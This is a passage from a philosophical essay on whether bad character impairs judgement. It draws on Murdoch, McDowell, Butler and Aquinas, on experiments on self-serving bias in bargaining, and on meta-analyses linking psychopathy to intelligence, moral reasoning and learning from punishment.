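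Someone who recognises cruelty but isn't moved by it may lack a deeper kind of understanding. In *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, Setiya (2013) reads Murdoch as holding that anyone who fully grasps a moral fact sees a reason to act on it. He considers the objection that a person could apply a moral concept correctly and be unmoved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers with Murdoch's distinction between two senses of knowing what a word means. A person can use "cruel" just as other English speakers do and still not understand cruelty in depth. Denham similarly says that we may hesitate to call it genuine understanding when someone recognises suffering without being moved in any way, and she thinks studies of psychopathic people support Murdoch.

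There may well be a deeper understanding of this sort. People who have nursed a dying parent often say they hadn't known what the word "grief" meant. But if being moved is part of what we mean by understanding, then Julius fails to understand people by definition, however well he predicts what they will do. He could pass any test of reading faces or guessing motives that didn't also require him to care.

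### Nelkin's argument about cruelty

The philosopher Dana Nelkin argues that someone who is incapable of seeing other people's interests as reasons can't be cruel. Talbert (2021) sets out her argument and replies to it in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*. The argument concerns an idealised psychopath, who reasons well in general but can't see another person's pain as a reason not to hurt them. He lacks moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Nelkin thinks he fails to respect people but doesn't *disrespect* them.

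She compares him with Psychlops, a simple creature that the philosopher Gary Watson imagined. Psychlops can judge only that something is tasty and that an action would get it a meal. If it ate a man, it would be treating his death as unimportant, but Watson says it is too simple to be malicious and is merely ferocious. Watson thinks human psychopaths are different, because they live among us as colleagues and relatives and can deliberately set themselves against us. Nelkin isn't convinced that this makes them any more capable of ill will.

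Nelkin's main argument compares cruelty with kindness. A psychopath might enjoy watching other people have a good time, just as he enjoys beer and car chases, and go out of his way to give them pleasure. Nelkin says we wouldn't call him kind, because he doesn't do it for their sake. By the same reasoning, cruelty should take more than enjoying people's pain. It takes a further judgement, for example that the victim's moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop, and the psychopath can't make judgements of that kind.

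Talbert replies that a victim can reasonably resent the psychopath whether or not "cruel" is strictly the right word. The psychopath weighs reasons much as other people do, and he decides that the victim's pain gives him no reason to hold back. Talbert treats the cheerful psychopath the same way. This man may not be kind in the full sense, but he is drawn to something that really is good, and something like gratitude towards him wouldn't be inappropriate.

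Talbert also finds a gap in Nelkin's reasoning. Nelkin contrasts insensitivity, which means not picking up on moral facts, with indifference, which means picking up on them and not caring. She thinks only indifference amounts to a vice like cruelty. But a person must actually understand the moral facts to be indifferent in this sense, and Nelkin requires only that he *could* understand them. Many ordinary wrongdoers could have seen that they were doing wrong but didn't, so if Nelkin's contrast excuses the psychopath, it may excuse them too.

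Talbert seems right about the gap, but Nelkin's argument is still a problem for the view that vice is moral blindness. If vice destroyed a person's ability to see pain as a reason, on her view the worst people would no longer be cruel. To avoid this, a defender could say that vice leaves the ability in place but keeps people from using it.

The dispute is about blame and doesn't depend on anyone's skill. Talbert imagines two people who each knowingly inflict the same injury on someone because it will help them get what they want. One is morally competent but doesn't stop to think about it, and the other is a psychopath.

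### An answer on McDowell's behalf

McDowell can accept what Williams says about cruelty. A cruel man knows that his victim is in pain, but he doesn't see the pain as a reason to stop. Vigani illustrates this kind of difference with a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without realising it. A virtuous woman walking behind him sees a chance to give it back, while a vicious woman who knows the same facts sees a chance to become a hundred dollars richer. If someone suggested that either woman do what the other did, she would ask why in the world she should.

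McDowell rejects the Humean split between fact and desire, on which the two women see the same thing but want different things, and talk of perception is only a metaphor. Saying that one of them notices the dropped money and also cares about other people's property doesn't explain why this concern comes first today, when tomorrow she might rightly ignore a dropped banknote to pull a child out of the road. To explain that, we need her whole idea of how to live, which McDowell thinks we can't describe without referring to how she sees particular cases.

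His reply depends on the claim that no rule captures what a virtuous person knows. Someone who thinks a long enough list of priorities would capture it can still describe the two women in Hume's way. It is also disputed whether the thief is missing anything. McDowell argued in 1978, against Foot's view at the time, that moral reasons don't depend on a person's desires. In *Categorical Moral Requirements*, Bakhurst (2022) defends him and argues that ordinary moral reasons don't need a further foundation in pure reason. If they are right, the thief overlooks a real reason to return the money, though the thief may have no such reason if Foot was right in 1972.

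On either description, though, the thief knows that the man hasn't noticed his loss, or she wouldn't dare to pick up the money. Similarly, in the comparison with courage, a soldier for whom danger is no reason to run can still count the guns facing him. A torturer for whom pain is no reason to stop can still judge how much more his victim will bear. McDowell's answer therefore keeps the claim about noticing by giving up any general connection between vice and poor information. A vicious person gets the reasons wrong, but he may have all the facts he needs for his purposes.

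The swindler's indifference to affection may still harm him indirectly, because people tend to stop looking at things they don't care about. He might study a widow's loneliness for weeks and never ask whether her neighbour is fond of her. If the neighbour then calls the police, the swindler will lose the money because he overlooked that fondness. But he would have a selfish reason to be more careful next time, and a patient swindler would have asked about the neighbours in the first place. We can't tell from McDowell's argument how common patient swindlers are.

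### Virtues that seem to need ignorance

Some good qualities also seem to keep people from seeing things. In *The Virtues of Ignorance* (1989), the philosopher Julia Driver argues that modest people underestimate themselves. On her view, a brilliant physicist who knows exactly how good she is and politely plays it down is well-mannered but not modest. This would explain why it sounds odd to say "I am modest", since a person who knows she is underrating herself should presumably correct the mistake. If Driver is right, at least one virtue requires a person to be wrong about something, so McDowell can't identify virtue in general with seeing things correctly.

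Owen Flanagan replied in 1990 that modest people only have to avoid *over*estimating themselves. Another reply is that the modest physicist knows how good she is but doesn't think it matters much or dwell on it. These replies seem right about modesty, because a surgeon who underrated her own skill might send a patient to someone worse.

Driver's other example is harder to explain away. She describes a virtue of "blind charity", which means seeing the good in people and not their faults, and finds it in Jane Bennet from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane keeps trusting Caroline Bingley long after her sister Elizabeth has seen through Caroline. McDowell could say that Jane isn't fully virtuous, because a fully virtuous person would see Caroline as she is. That would protect his theory, but many readers would still call Jane the better-natured sister. M's new view of D might also be blind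 charity, if D really was rather rude.

Friendship raises a similar problem. In *Friendship and Belief* (2004), Simon Keller imagines Eric going to hear his friend Rebecca read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually mediocre. Keller thinks a good friend would be disposed to expect good things of her poems, although Eric would have no such hopes for a stranger on the same stage.

Sarah Stroud argues in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006) that when good friends hear that a friend has behaved badly, they question the story more closely than they would question one about a stranger, and look harder for an innocent explanation. They often end up with a kinder view than an outsider would reach from the same report. This is close to motivated reasoning, in which people favour the conclusion they want to reach, though the motive here is decent. Stroud concludes that the demands of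 friendship can conflict with the usual standards for forming beliefs.

One answer is that friends have more evidence. Someone who has known a man for twenty years is right to doubt a single rumour about him. This covers many cases, but Stroud claims that a good friend thinks better of someone than the evidence justifies. Another answer is that loyalty concerns only what people say and do, so a friend could defend the man in public and keep an open mind in private. But most of us would be hurt to learn that a friend who had defended us had privately thought us guilty.

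If Driver, Keller and Stroud are even partly right, good character can make people less accurate about those they think well of. Bad character may sometimes improve people's judgment, at least of others who share it. For example, the swindler would probably spot a thief among applicants for a cashier's job sooner than Jane Bennet would.

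## How self-interest and self-deception distort judgement

People bend evidence for their own sake, not only for someone else's as a loyal friend does when he hunts for an innocent explanation. Suppose a man has been cheating his business partner and wants to go on thinking of himself as fair. He remembers every morning the partner came in late and forgets the weekends the partner worked. He doesn't have to invent anything, because he looks harder for evidence that favours him and is less critical of it. This is motivated reasoning. If vice often leads to it, vice could damage people's beliefs about ordinary matters, such as who did how much of the work, as well as their beliefs about right and wrong.

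### Vice that is unaware of itself

Aristotle says that vice, unlike weakness of will, is "unconscious of itself" (1150b36). He need not mean that vicious people deceive themselves, since a person can be unaware of his vice without distorting any evidence.

Martin, who stayed at the wedding for the wine, may have all the facts of the evening right. His false idea of what is worth having is enough to explain why he doesn't know that he lives badly, so we don't need to assume that he is deceiving himself. Similarly, a man born colour-blind may not find out for years, without deceiving himself.

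Self-deception requires at least an inkling of the thing one would rather not know. A man who thinks he ought to drink less has a reason to miscount his drinks, but Martin has none if he sincerely believes that pleasure is all that matters. On Aristotle's definitions, then, we might expect more self-deception from people who are becoming vicious than from those who already are. That would fit Barney's proposal that a bad person's excuses keep his habit going until it becomes a settled state.

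### Butler on King David and the spendthrift

In his sermon *Upon Self-Deceit*, the English clergyman Joseph Butler tried to explain how people fool themselves. He preached it at the Rolls Chapel in London and published it with fourteen others in 1726, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*.

Butler starts from the biblical story of King David, who committed adultery with Bathsheba and then had her husband killed. Nearly a year later, the prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man with plenty of sheep who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David is furious and says the man must die. Nathan replies, "Thou art the man." As far as Butler can tell from the story, David had felt no remorse in all that time, yet his moral judgement works well when he thinks the case is someone else's.

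Butler argues that self-interest distorts judgement by directing attention. He says we know only what we attend to, and someone focused on his own interest attends to one side of the question. Such a person notices the smallest point in his own favour and overlooks the most obvious points against him. Thinking for longer hardly helps, because he is looking for ways to justify the act to himself rather than trying to find out whether it is right.

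Butler thinks self-deception distorts some people's judgement more widely than others'. Some people judge badly about everything that concerns them, including their money and reputation, but may still have "the rightest judgment in all other matters". Others judge badly only where a favourite passion is involved, so a covetous man can be fair about his own affairs as long as they don't involve money. In bad cases, self-deception also affects how people judge others, and an ambitious man may start to approve of other people's ambition. But Butler thinks that common wickedness is mainly a fault of temper and passion, and that self-deceivers are unusual in extending it to the understanding.

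He adds that self-deceit is easiest where no exact rule exists. Everyone knows what murder is, but nobody can say precisely where strict dealing ends and oppression begins, so a harsh landlord can easily think of himself as businesslike.

Butler's example of the spendthrift comes closest to showing that self-deceit can spoil someone's planning. People who are running through a fortune often refuse to look at their accounts because they already know roughly how bad the news is. They are telling the truth when they say they had no idea they owed so much, and ruin comes sooner than they expected. Their wish to avoid an unpleasant thought has left them wrong about simple arithmetic. But this error depends on discomfort, and a spendthrift who felt none about his debts could keep accurate track of them.

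### Pleasure as a distraction

About 450 years before Butler, Thomas Aquinas described how vice can harm thinking without self-deception. In *Whether blindness of mind and dulness of sense arise from sins*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that lust causes blindness of mind, which shuts out nearly all knowledge of spiritual things, and that gluttony causes dullness of sense, which weakens a person's understanding of them. He reasons that pleasure fixes people's attention on whatever they enjoy, so they do everything else half-heartedly or not at all. Abstract thought requires turning away from the things we see and touch, and the pleasures of food and sex make that especially hard.

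Preoccupation with bodily pleasure could impair thinking in general. Someone who thinks constantly about food will be bad at theology and presumably at geometry too, although Aristotle thought that pleasure doesn't distort our judgements about triangles. But Aquinas immediately limits the claim in response to Augustine's remark that many unclean people know many truths. He concedes that some slaves of bodily vice can at times think subtly, thanks to natural talent or acquired habit. He says the flesh hinders the intellect but doesn't alter it. Their attention keeps wandering, so their vice is "a clog on their knowledge".

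The glutton is therefore distracted rather than stupid, and a toothache might distract him just as much. The argument gives no reason to expect poor reasoning from a fanatic who eats sparingly or a miser who enjoys arithmetic. It may even imply that a swindler who enjoys fraud should be unusually good at it, if people do best what they enjoy.

### Twenty-seven pages about a motorcycle accident

Butler and Aquinas relied on observation and argument. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, reports an experiment on whether being on one side of a dispute changes how people read evidence. Landeo (2014) describes the design in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*. Public policy and law students worked in pairs. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the car driver.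 Both read the same testimony, police reports and maps, and each knew that the other had the same file. A judge in Texas had read the file and awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the students didn't know the figure.

Before negotiating, the students privately wrote down what they thought would be a fair settlement and what they thought the judge had awarded. They earned an extra dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the judge's award. They then had half an hour to agree, and both sides submitted a figure every five minutes. Each round without agreement cost them legal fees, and if all six rounds failed, the judge's award applied.

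Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, reports the stakes in real money, at one dollar for every $10,000 in the case. The defendant started with $10. If the pair failed to agree, the defendant paid the plaintiff $3.06 and each lost $2.50 in fees, which left the plaintiff with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44. The deadlock therefore cost them half of the original $10.

The experimenters varied when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they opened the file, while others found out only after reading it and writing down their estimates. When they bargained, everyone had the same facts and incentives. Yet 28 per cent of the pairs who had known their sides from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs who had known their side while reading named higher figures than defendants did, both for a fair settlement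 and for the judge's award. Each side also thought a judge would give more weight to the arguments in its favour.

Such a gap can block an agreement. Landeo explains the legal economist Steven Shavell's rule that a case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by at least their combined legal costs. Suppose the plaintiff expects $50,000, the defendant expects to pay $25,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The plaintiff won't accept less than $40,000 and the defendant won't offer more than $35,000. If the plaintiff had expected only $40,000, he would have accepted anything above $30,000, and they could have settled.

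Three of the researchers later tried to remove the bias. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave the same case to 49 pairs of MBA students, who all knew their sides before reading it, and asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses in own case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
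| Average gap between the two predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Butler had similarly advised people to ask which fault an enemy who knew them well would accuse them of, and then to examine themselves for it. He was also astonished that everyone notices this partiality in others but thinks himself an exception. When Babcock and colleagues merely told people about the bias, the warning had no effect, because people expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune.

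Pairs that deadlocked in the 1997 experiment differed by $41,800 on average in their predictions of the judge's award. A deadlock cost the two sides about $50,000 in combined fees, more than the gap in their predictions, so by Shavell's rule the average deadlocked pair should still have settled at the start. Perhaps they rejected offers because they thought them unfair, or each side expected the other, who had read the same file, to agree with it eventually.

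The effect may also be smaller than the original result suggests. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Students who learned their roles early were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, because the results went in the same direction and the students' one-sided weighing of the arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlements.

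Outside the laboratory, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report that teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania also had self-serving ideas of fairness. Autor points out that negotiators may say such things for strategic reasons. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, cite a study of some 2,000 Californian civil trials in which lawyers and clients often rejected offers that were better than the trial result, at a total cost to clients of more than $1 billion. Plaintiffs made this mistake in 61 per cent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100, and defendants in 24 per cent, at an average cost of $1.14 million. But some of this must have been bad luck, because even an unbiased lawyer will sometimes reject an offer and then do worse at trial.

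The bargaining experiments show that having a side can cost people money by distorting their view of the facts, but they don't show that vice has this effect. The students were ordinary people, and the experimenters chose the plaintiffs at random. Vicious people would do worse only if they had a stake in more questions than other people, or resisted the bias less.

### Whether the bias needs a motive

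We would learn more about vice from the experiments if the students were biased because they *wanted* to win. Landeo quotes the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who held that self-serving biases "do not occur in the absence of motivational pressures", but Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, is less sure.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two leading American law schools act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading in a classroom exercise. In each group, one student argued for the government, one argued for the accused trader and one was the judge. Most had learned their role less than an hour before. Afterwards they predicted who would really win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would, compared with 40 per cent of the judges and a fifth of those who had argued against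 it. Reminding some students beforehand that they were now giving their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference to the gap.

The students had nothing left to win when they made their predictions. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias" and thinks an effect like this fits better with a habit of making evidence cohere. Someone who has spent forty minutes building a case arranges the facts into a story in which his side is right, and he remembers it after the argument ends. Spamann also notes that a gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70 per cent of the students were unbiased.

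Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help much either. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, gave students the role of an assistant to the prosecution or the defence in a criminal case. Stark and Milyavsky report that offering 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's decision didn't reduce the bias.

If coherence is the right explanation, arguing one side of a case distorts judgement whatever a person's character, and a conscientious public defender would be affected as badly as a crook. Motives could still matter in everyday life, because they help determine which cases people build. The man who cheated his partner chose to build the case that the partner was lazy, and may have been working on it for years.

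Stark and Milyavsky looked for a trait that makes some people more biased than others. They gave a similar injury case to 468 students at twelve American law schools and measured their "need for closure", a preference for a definite answer over an ambiguous one. Students with a strong need for closure were more biased. Need for closure is a style of thinking, not a vice, and plenty of kind and honest people dislike ambiguity.

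Listing the weaknesses in their own case made these students' predictions of the court's decision less biased, but not their views about what would be fair. A bias about facts may therefore be easier to correct than a bias about what one deserves. Even the improvement in prediction may not extend beyond the classroom, since researchers who tried the same remedy on practising lawyers with real cases couldn't reproduce it.

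### People who cheat and people in prison

*Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, by von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, reports three experiments that link biased thinking more closely to bad conduct. Some participants flattered themselves by rating a task they had done well at as more important than one they had failed. These participants were also the ones who cheated on a set of maths problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional.

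This is similar to Butler's point about vices with no exact definition. The cheats seem to have wanted both the extra marks and a good opinion of themselves, and they took the marks when they could have both. They may also have been afraid of what the experimenters would think. Someone who didn't care about being honest wouldn't have needed the excuse. The result concerns how people see their own conduct, and gives no reason to think the cheats were worse at maths.

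People can keep a good opinion of themselves after a criminal conviction. In *Behind Bars but Above the Bar*, Constantine Sedikides and colleagues (2014) asked 79 prisoners in England to compare themselves with the average prisoner and the average member of the public on traits including being moral, honest, trustworthy and law-abiding. The prisoners rated themselves above the average prisoner on every trait, and above the average member of the public on every trait except being law-abiding, on which they rated themselves about equal.

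*Self-Serving Bias Rides Again* (Macmillan Learning, 2014) points out that most people rate themselves as more ethical than others, and even as less biased in judging themselves. The prisoners did the same, and without a matching group of people outside prison, the study can't show that criminals are especially blind to their own faults. Nor is a prisoner necessarily vicious in Aristotle's sense. A man serving two years for a fight outside a pub may really be kinder than average most of the time.

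The prisoners rated themselves less favourably on being law-abiding, where the evidence was plainest. Honesty and kindness are open to generous interpretation, but a prison sentence is hard to dispute. Even so, "about equal" is a remarkable rating for prisoners to give themselves. A prisoner can also overrate his honesty and still judge correctly which warders are strict and when his appeal is due.

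### Seeing an accident as an attack

Aggressive children are a different case, because their mistake is about other people. In a typical study, a researcher tells a child a story in which another child knocks over his model or hits him with a ball, without making clear whether it was an accident. The researcher then asks why it happened. Psychologists call the tendency to assume the other child meant it "hostile attribution".

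*Hostile Attribution of Intent and Aggressive Behavior* (Orobio de Castro and colleagues, 2002) combined 41 studies of about 6,000 children and found an average correlation of about 0.17 between assuming hostile intent and aggression. As a rough guide, if half of all children tended to assume hostility, about 58 per cent of the more aggressive half would do so, compared with about 42 per cent of the less aggressive half. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef and colleagues, 2019) combined 111 studies of more than 29,000 children and again found a modest link, which was stronger when the situation engaged the children's emotions.

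This is better evidence than the bargaining experiments for a connection between a bad trait and mistakes about ordinary facts. Whether somebody threw a ball on purpose is a factual question, and a child who keeps getting it wrong will lose friends. But it isn't clear that the aggression causes the mistakes. A child may hit out because he expects to be attacked. Or adults or other children may have treated him badly, making him both suspicious and aggressive. Among people already in a conflict, anger can come first, and Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which wanting to retaliate made people see more hostility in ambiguous behaviour.

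His suspicions may also be partly correct. Children he has hit probably do mean him harm more often, and his manner may provoke others. Autor describes an experiment on interrogation that shows how an expectation can produce its own evidence. Students questioned suspects about a mock theft after hearing either that most suspects were guilty or that most were innocent. People who later listened to recordings found the suspects more defensive when their questioners had expected guilt.

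Hostile attribution doesn't look much like Butler's self-deceit, either. Few children *want* to believe that their classmates hate them, though the belief gives an excuse to a boy who has just punched one of them. Children also lack the settled character that Aristotle requires for vice. At most, the studies suggest that one bad tendency goes with one kind of mistake.

### Two treasurers

Suppose Nina and Otto are treasurers of two rowing clubs. Each club has £6,000 in the bank at the start of the year and must pay £4,000 for insurance in the ninth month. Each treasurer secretly takes £300 a month, and no other money comes in or goes out.

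Nina thinks she is honest. She calls the money she takes a loan each time and means to pay it back. She never adds up the total, but would guess it was about £1,000. By the end of the eighth month she has taken £2,400, and only £3,600 is left. The insurance payment fails and the club finds out. Otto knows he is stealing and doesn't mind. He keeps a private tally, stops after six months with £4,200 in the account, and pays the bill on time.

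Otto is more vicious than Nina in Aristotle's sense, but he judges the facts better. Nina goes wrong because she is protecting the kind of self-image that Otto has given up, much as Butler's spendthrift avoids his accounts because he can't bear to see them. Someone with a guilty pleasure might go wrong in a similar way, like a smoker who finds fault with every study of lung cancer. But a smoker who openly prefers cigarettes to a long life can accept the studies and keep smoking.

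Nina's self-deception may also have advantages. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly to deceive others better. If the club's chairman had asked about the accounts in the fifth month, Nina might have reassured him more convincingly than Otto could have, because she half believed what she was saying.

The outcome also depends on which vice a person has. Greed gives Otto a reason to count accurately, because mistakes cost him money. Vanity would be more dangerous, because a vain man has a self-image to protect in whatever he does. If Otto were vain about his cunning, he might decide that the club would never notice a late insurance payment, and take another £300.

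## Whether bad character goes with lower ability in people

If vice made people worse at reasoning about every subject, bad people should do worse than others on tests unrelated to ethics, such as defining words or finding the next shape in a series. Otto, who kept an accurate tally of what he stole from his rowing club, is an invented case, but psychologists have tested tens of thousands of real people. There is no test for vice in Aristotle's sense, so their results concern traits that resemble it.

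### How psychologists score bad character

The trait researchers have studied most is psychopathy, a personality disorder that combines callousness and lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare designed for use with prisoners. An assessor interviews a man, reads his records, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty items. The philosopher Monique Wonderly explains in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that a score of 30 out of 40 is enough for a diagnosis and that the average person scores about 4. Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* that fewer than 1 per cent of people meet the criteria, compared with 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners.

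Researchers split the checklist into two factors. Factor 1 has an interpersonal part (superficial charm, lying, manipulation) and an affective part (callousness, shallow emotions). Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible way of life and a history of bad behaviour.

The "dark triad" consists of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Machiavellianism is a cold, manipulative approach to other people without firm moral standards, and narcissism is a sense of superiority together with a wish to dominate. Outside prisons, researchers usually measure all three with self-report questionnaires, which are poorly suited to identifying dishonest people because they may lie in their answers.

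These traits are imperfect stand-ins for vice. The PCL-R gives points for impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so a high scorer is partly a bad planner by definition. A man who hits people whenever he loses his temper earns points whether or not he thinks hitting people is a good idea, but Aristotle would call him vicious only if he does. The fanatic who sleeps on the floor might score quite low. But nearly everyone would count callousness, lying and manipulation as signs of bad character, so if vice goes with poor reasoning in general, those items are a good place to look for the connection.

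### Intelligence

Psychologists have proposed two opposite links between the dark triad and intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because they can avoid the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people turn to manipulation because they aren't bright enough to succeed by respectable means. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people and found no support for either. The average correlations between the three traits and intelligence ranged from −.05 to +.03, where 0 means no connection and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

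O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, included offenders and patients, and found a correlation of −.075 between psychopathy and intelligence among 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were about +.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, in samples of about 1,900 and 2,600 people respectively. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, covered 94 studies and 46,784 people and found a correlation of −.07 for psychopathy. The two psychopathy figures are close, but they aren't independent because they rest partly on the same studies.

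IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. With a correlation of −.07 between psychopathy and IQ, someone more psychopathic than about 84 per cent of people (one standard deviation above average) has an expected IQ of 99. If we picked two people at random, the more psychopathic one would have the lower IQ about 52 times in 100.

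The table gives the same calculation for other traits. The first two correlations come from Michels and the rest from Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues.

| Trait | Correlation with IQ | Expected IQ of someone one standard deviation above average in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +.02 | 100 |
| Narcissism | +.02 | 100 |
| Psychopathy, total score | −.07 | 99 |
| Charm, lying and manipulation (Factor 1, interpersonal) | +.14 | 102 |
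| Callousness and shallow emotions (Factor 1, affective) | −.16 | 98 |
| Impulsive and antisocial way of life (Factor 2) | −.09 | 99 |

The figure for charm and manipulation is shaky. It falls to −.03 on purely verbal tests, and Michels found no connection at all.

The figure for callousness matters more here, because callousness is closer to vice than impulsiveness is. It is some of the best evidence in these studies for the claim about reasoning in general, though it amounts to only two or three IQ points. But it doesn't show that callousness makes people less intelligent. Assessors judge a man's feelings partly from what he says in an interview, and an inarticulate man may seem colder than he is. That can't be the whole explanation, because callous people also did slightly worse on non-verbal tests (−.12). Something else, such as a violent childhood, could also make people both more callous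 and worse at tests.

Michels also has one result that doesn't fit the others. Seven research teams supplied their original data on 966 people. Most of these data sets showed a correlation of about −.1, but when Michels pooled them the correlation was −.32, or nearly five IQ points for each standard deviation of psychopathy. Perhaps the people within each study were too similar to show the full connection. But pooling also mixes in differences between the studies. If one team tested violent young offenders with little schooling and another tested a milder and better-educated group, the combined data would show a strong correlation even if neither group showed one by itself. Michels trusts the larger analysis more, and that seems right, although the discrepancy remains unexplained.

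Clearer Thinking, which publishes online tools for better reasoning, is a smaller and more informal source that also covers sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain. In its sample of 701 people, IQ correlated −.24 with sadism, −.20 with narcissism and −.02 with Machiavellianism. The narcissism figure conflicts with Michels's result from a larger number of people, so the sadism figure needs replicating before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, IQ would be three or four points lower, on average, for each standard deviation increase in sadism. That wouldn't contradict Williams's point that cruel people have to be sensitive to their victims' feelings, because IQ tests don't measure that sensitivity.

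### Telling right from wrong

Bad character could leave IQ almost untouched and still damage people's understanding of morality. Psychologists have often tested this understanding with a task they first used on children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even then. As Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, James Blair found that psychopaths had trouble with this distinction. They said that none of the acts would be acceptable, even if an authority allowed them.

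In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested how well 109 imprisoned offenders could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Prisoners have a reason to sound strict about rules in front of researchers, so the study used a forced-choice version of the task that made strategic answers less useful. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders did, but IQ and some individual parts of the psychopathy checklist helped to predict it.

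Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In one well-known pair of dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, in the first, or pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path, in the second. Most people are more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. All three groups showed this pattern, and the psychopaths were no more willing than the others, on average, to approve of harming someone for a greater benefit.

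However, on four of the dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often, and fourteen people are too few to distinguish such gaps from chance. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, the psychologists Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of .16 between psychopathy and unusual choices in such dilemmas, and one of .10 with less developed moral reasoning. Even the .16 isn't straightforwardly a measure of error, because the "unusual" choice was to sacrifice one person to save several, which many moral philosophers think is correct.

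Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, thinks such tests miss something. He and his colleagues gave prisoners a rapid word task, in which a word like "murder" normally triggers a negative reaction before anyone has time to fake one. In highly psychopathic prisoners this reaction was weak or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that these prisoners can state moral rules but don't *appreciate* them.

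This resembles the dispute over whether Murdoch's Julius King really understands the people he manipulates. A man can lack the reaction and still know that a jury will have it, and that knowledge is what he needs to stay out of prison. But some psychopathic people may also misjudge how others react. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers were asked for their own view and others for society's. The results suggest that psychopathic people differ from others both in their personal standards and in their understanding of what society finds wrong.

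Wonderly repeats a remark from Hare's interviews that shows how such a mistake might arise. A rapist with a high PCL-R score said that he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". His error is factual as well as ethical, since he misjudged what fear is like for most people.

### Losing money on the same number

The strongest evidence that psychopathic people are bad at getting what they want comes from experiments on learning from punishment. In 1986 the psychologists Joseph Newman and David Kosson had prisoners learn by trial and error which numbers to respond to. Responding won money for some numbers and lost it for others. Psychopathic prisoners kept responding to the losing numbers more often than other prisoners did. But when they could only avoid losses, not win money, they did as well as the others.

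So these men could learn from punishment, but they had trouble noticing a reason to stop while pursuing a reward. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, examined later tests of this idea in 94 samples with 7,340 people. They found a correlation of .20 between psychopathy and difficulty in adjusting behaviour, nearly three times the size of the correlation with IQ. The correlation also appeared in tasks with no emotional content, so it isn't just a matter of not caring about other people's distress.

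Smith and Lilienfeld found signs that researchers had published successful tests more readily than failed ones. If so, the true correlation is probably smaller. They also point out that the theory behind the experiments conflicts with several well-established findings about psychopathy. Even so, being unable to stop while winning is a serious weakness in a swindler, and it is the weakness that ruins the knaves Hume describes.

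Researchers have also tested planning and self-control more directly. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024) combined 50 studies of 5,694 people in twelve countries. Psychopathic people did slightly worse at planning and at holding back a tempting response, but the researchers found these weaknesses only with the impulsive and antisocial traits of psychopathy. People high in interpersonal and affective traits, such as boldness, had no such weakness and sometimes did better than average.

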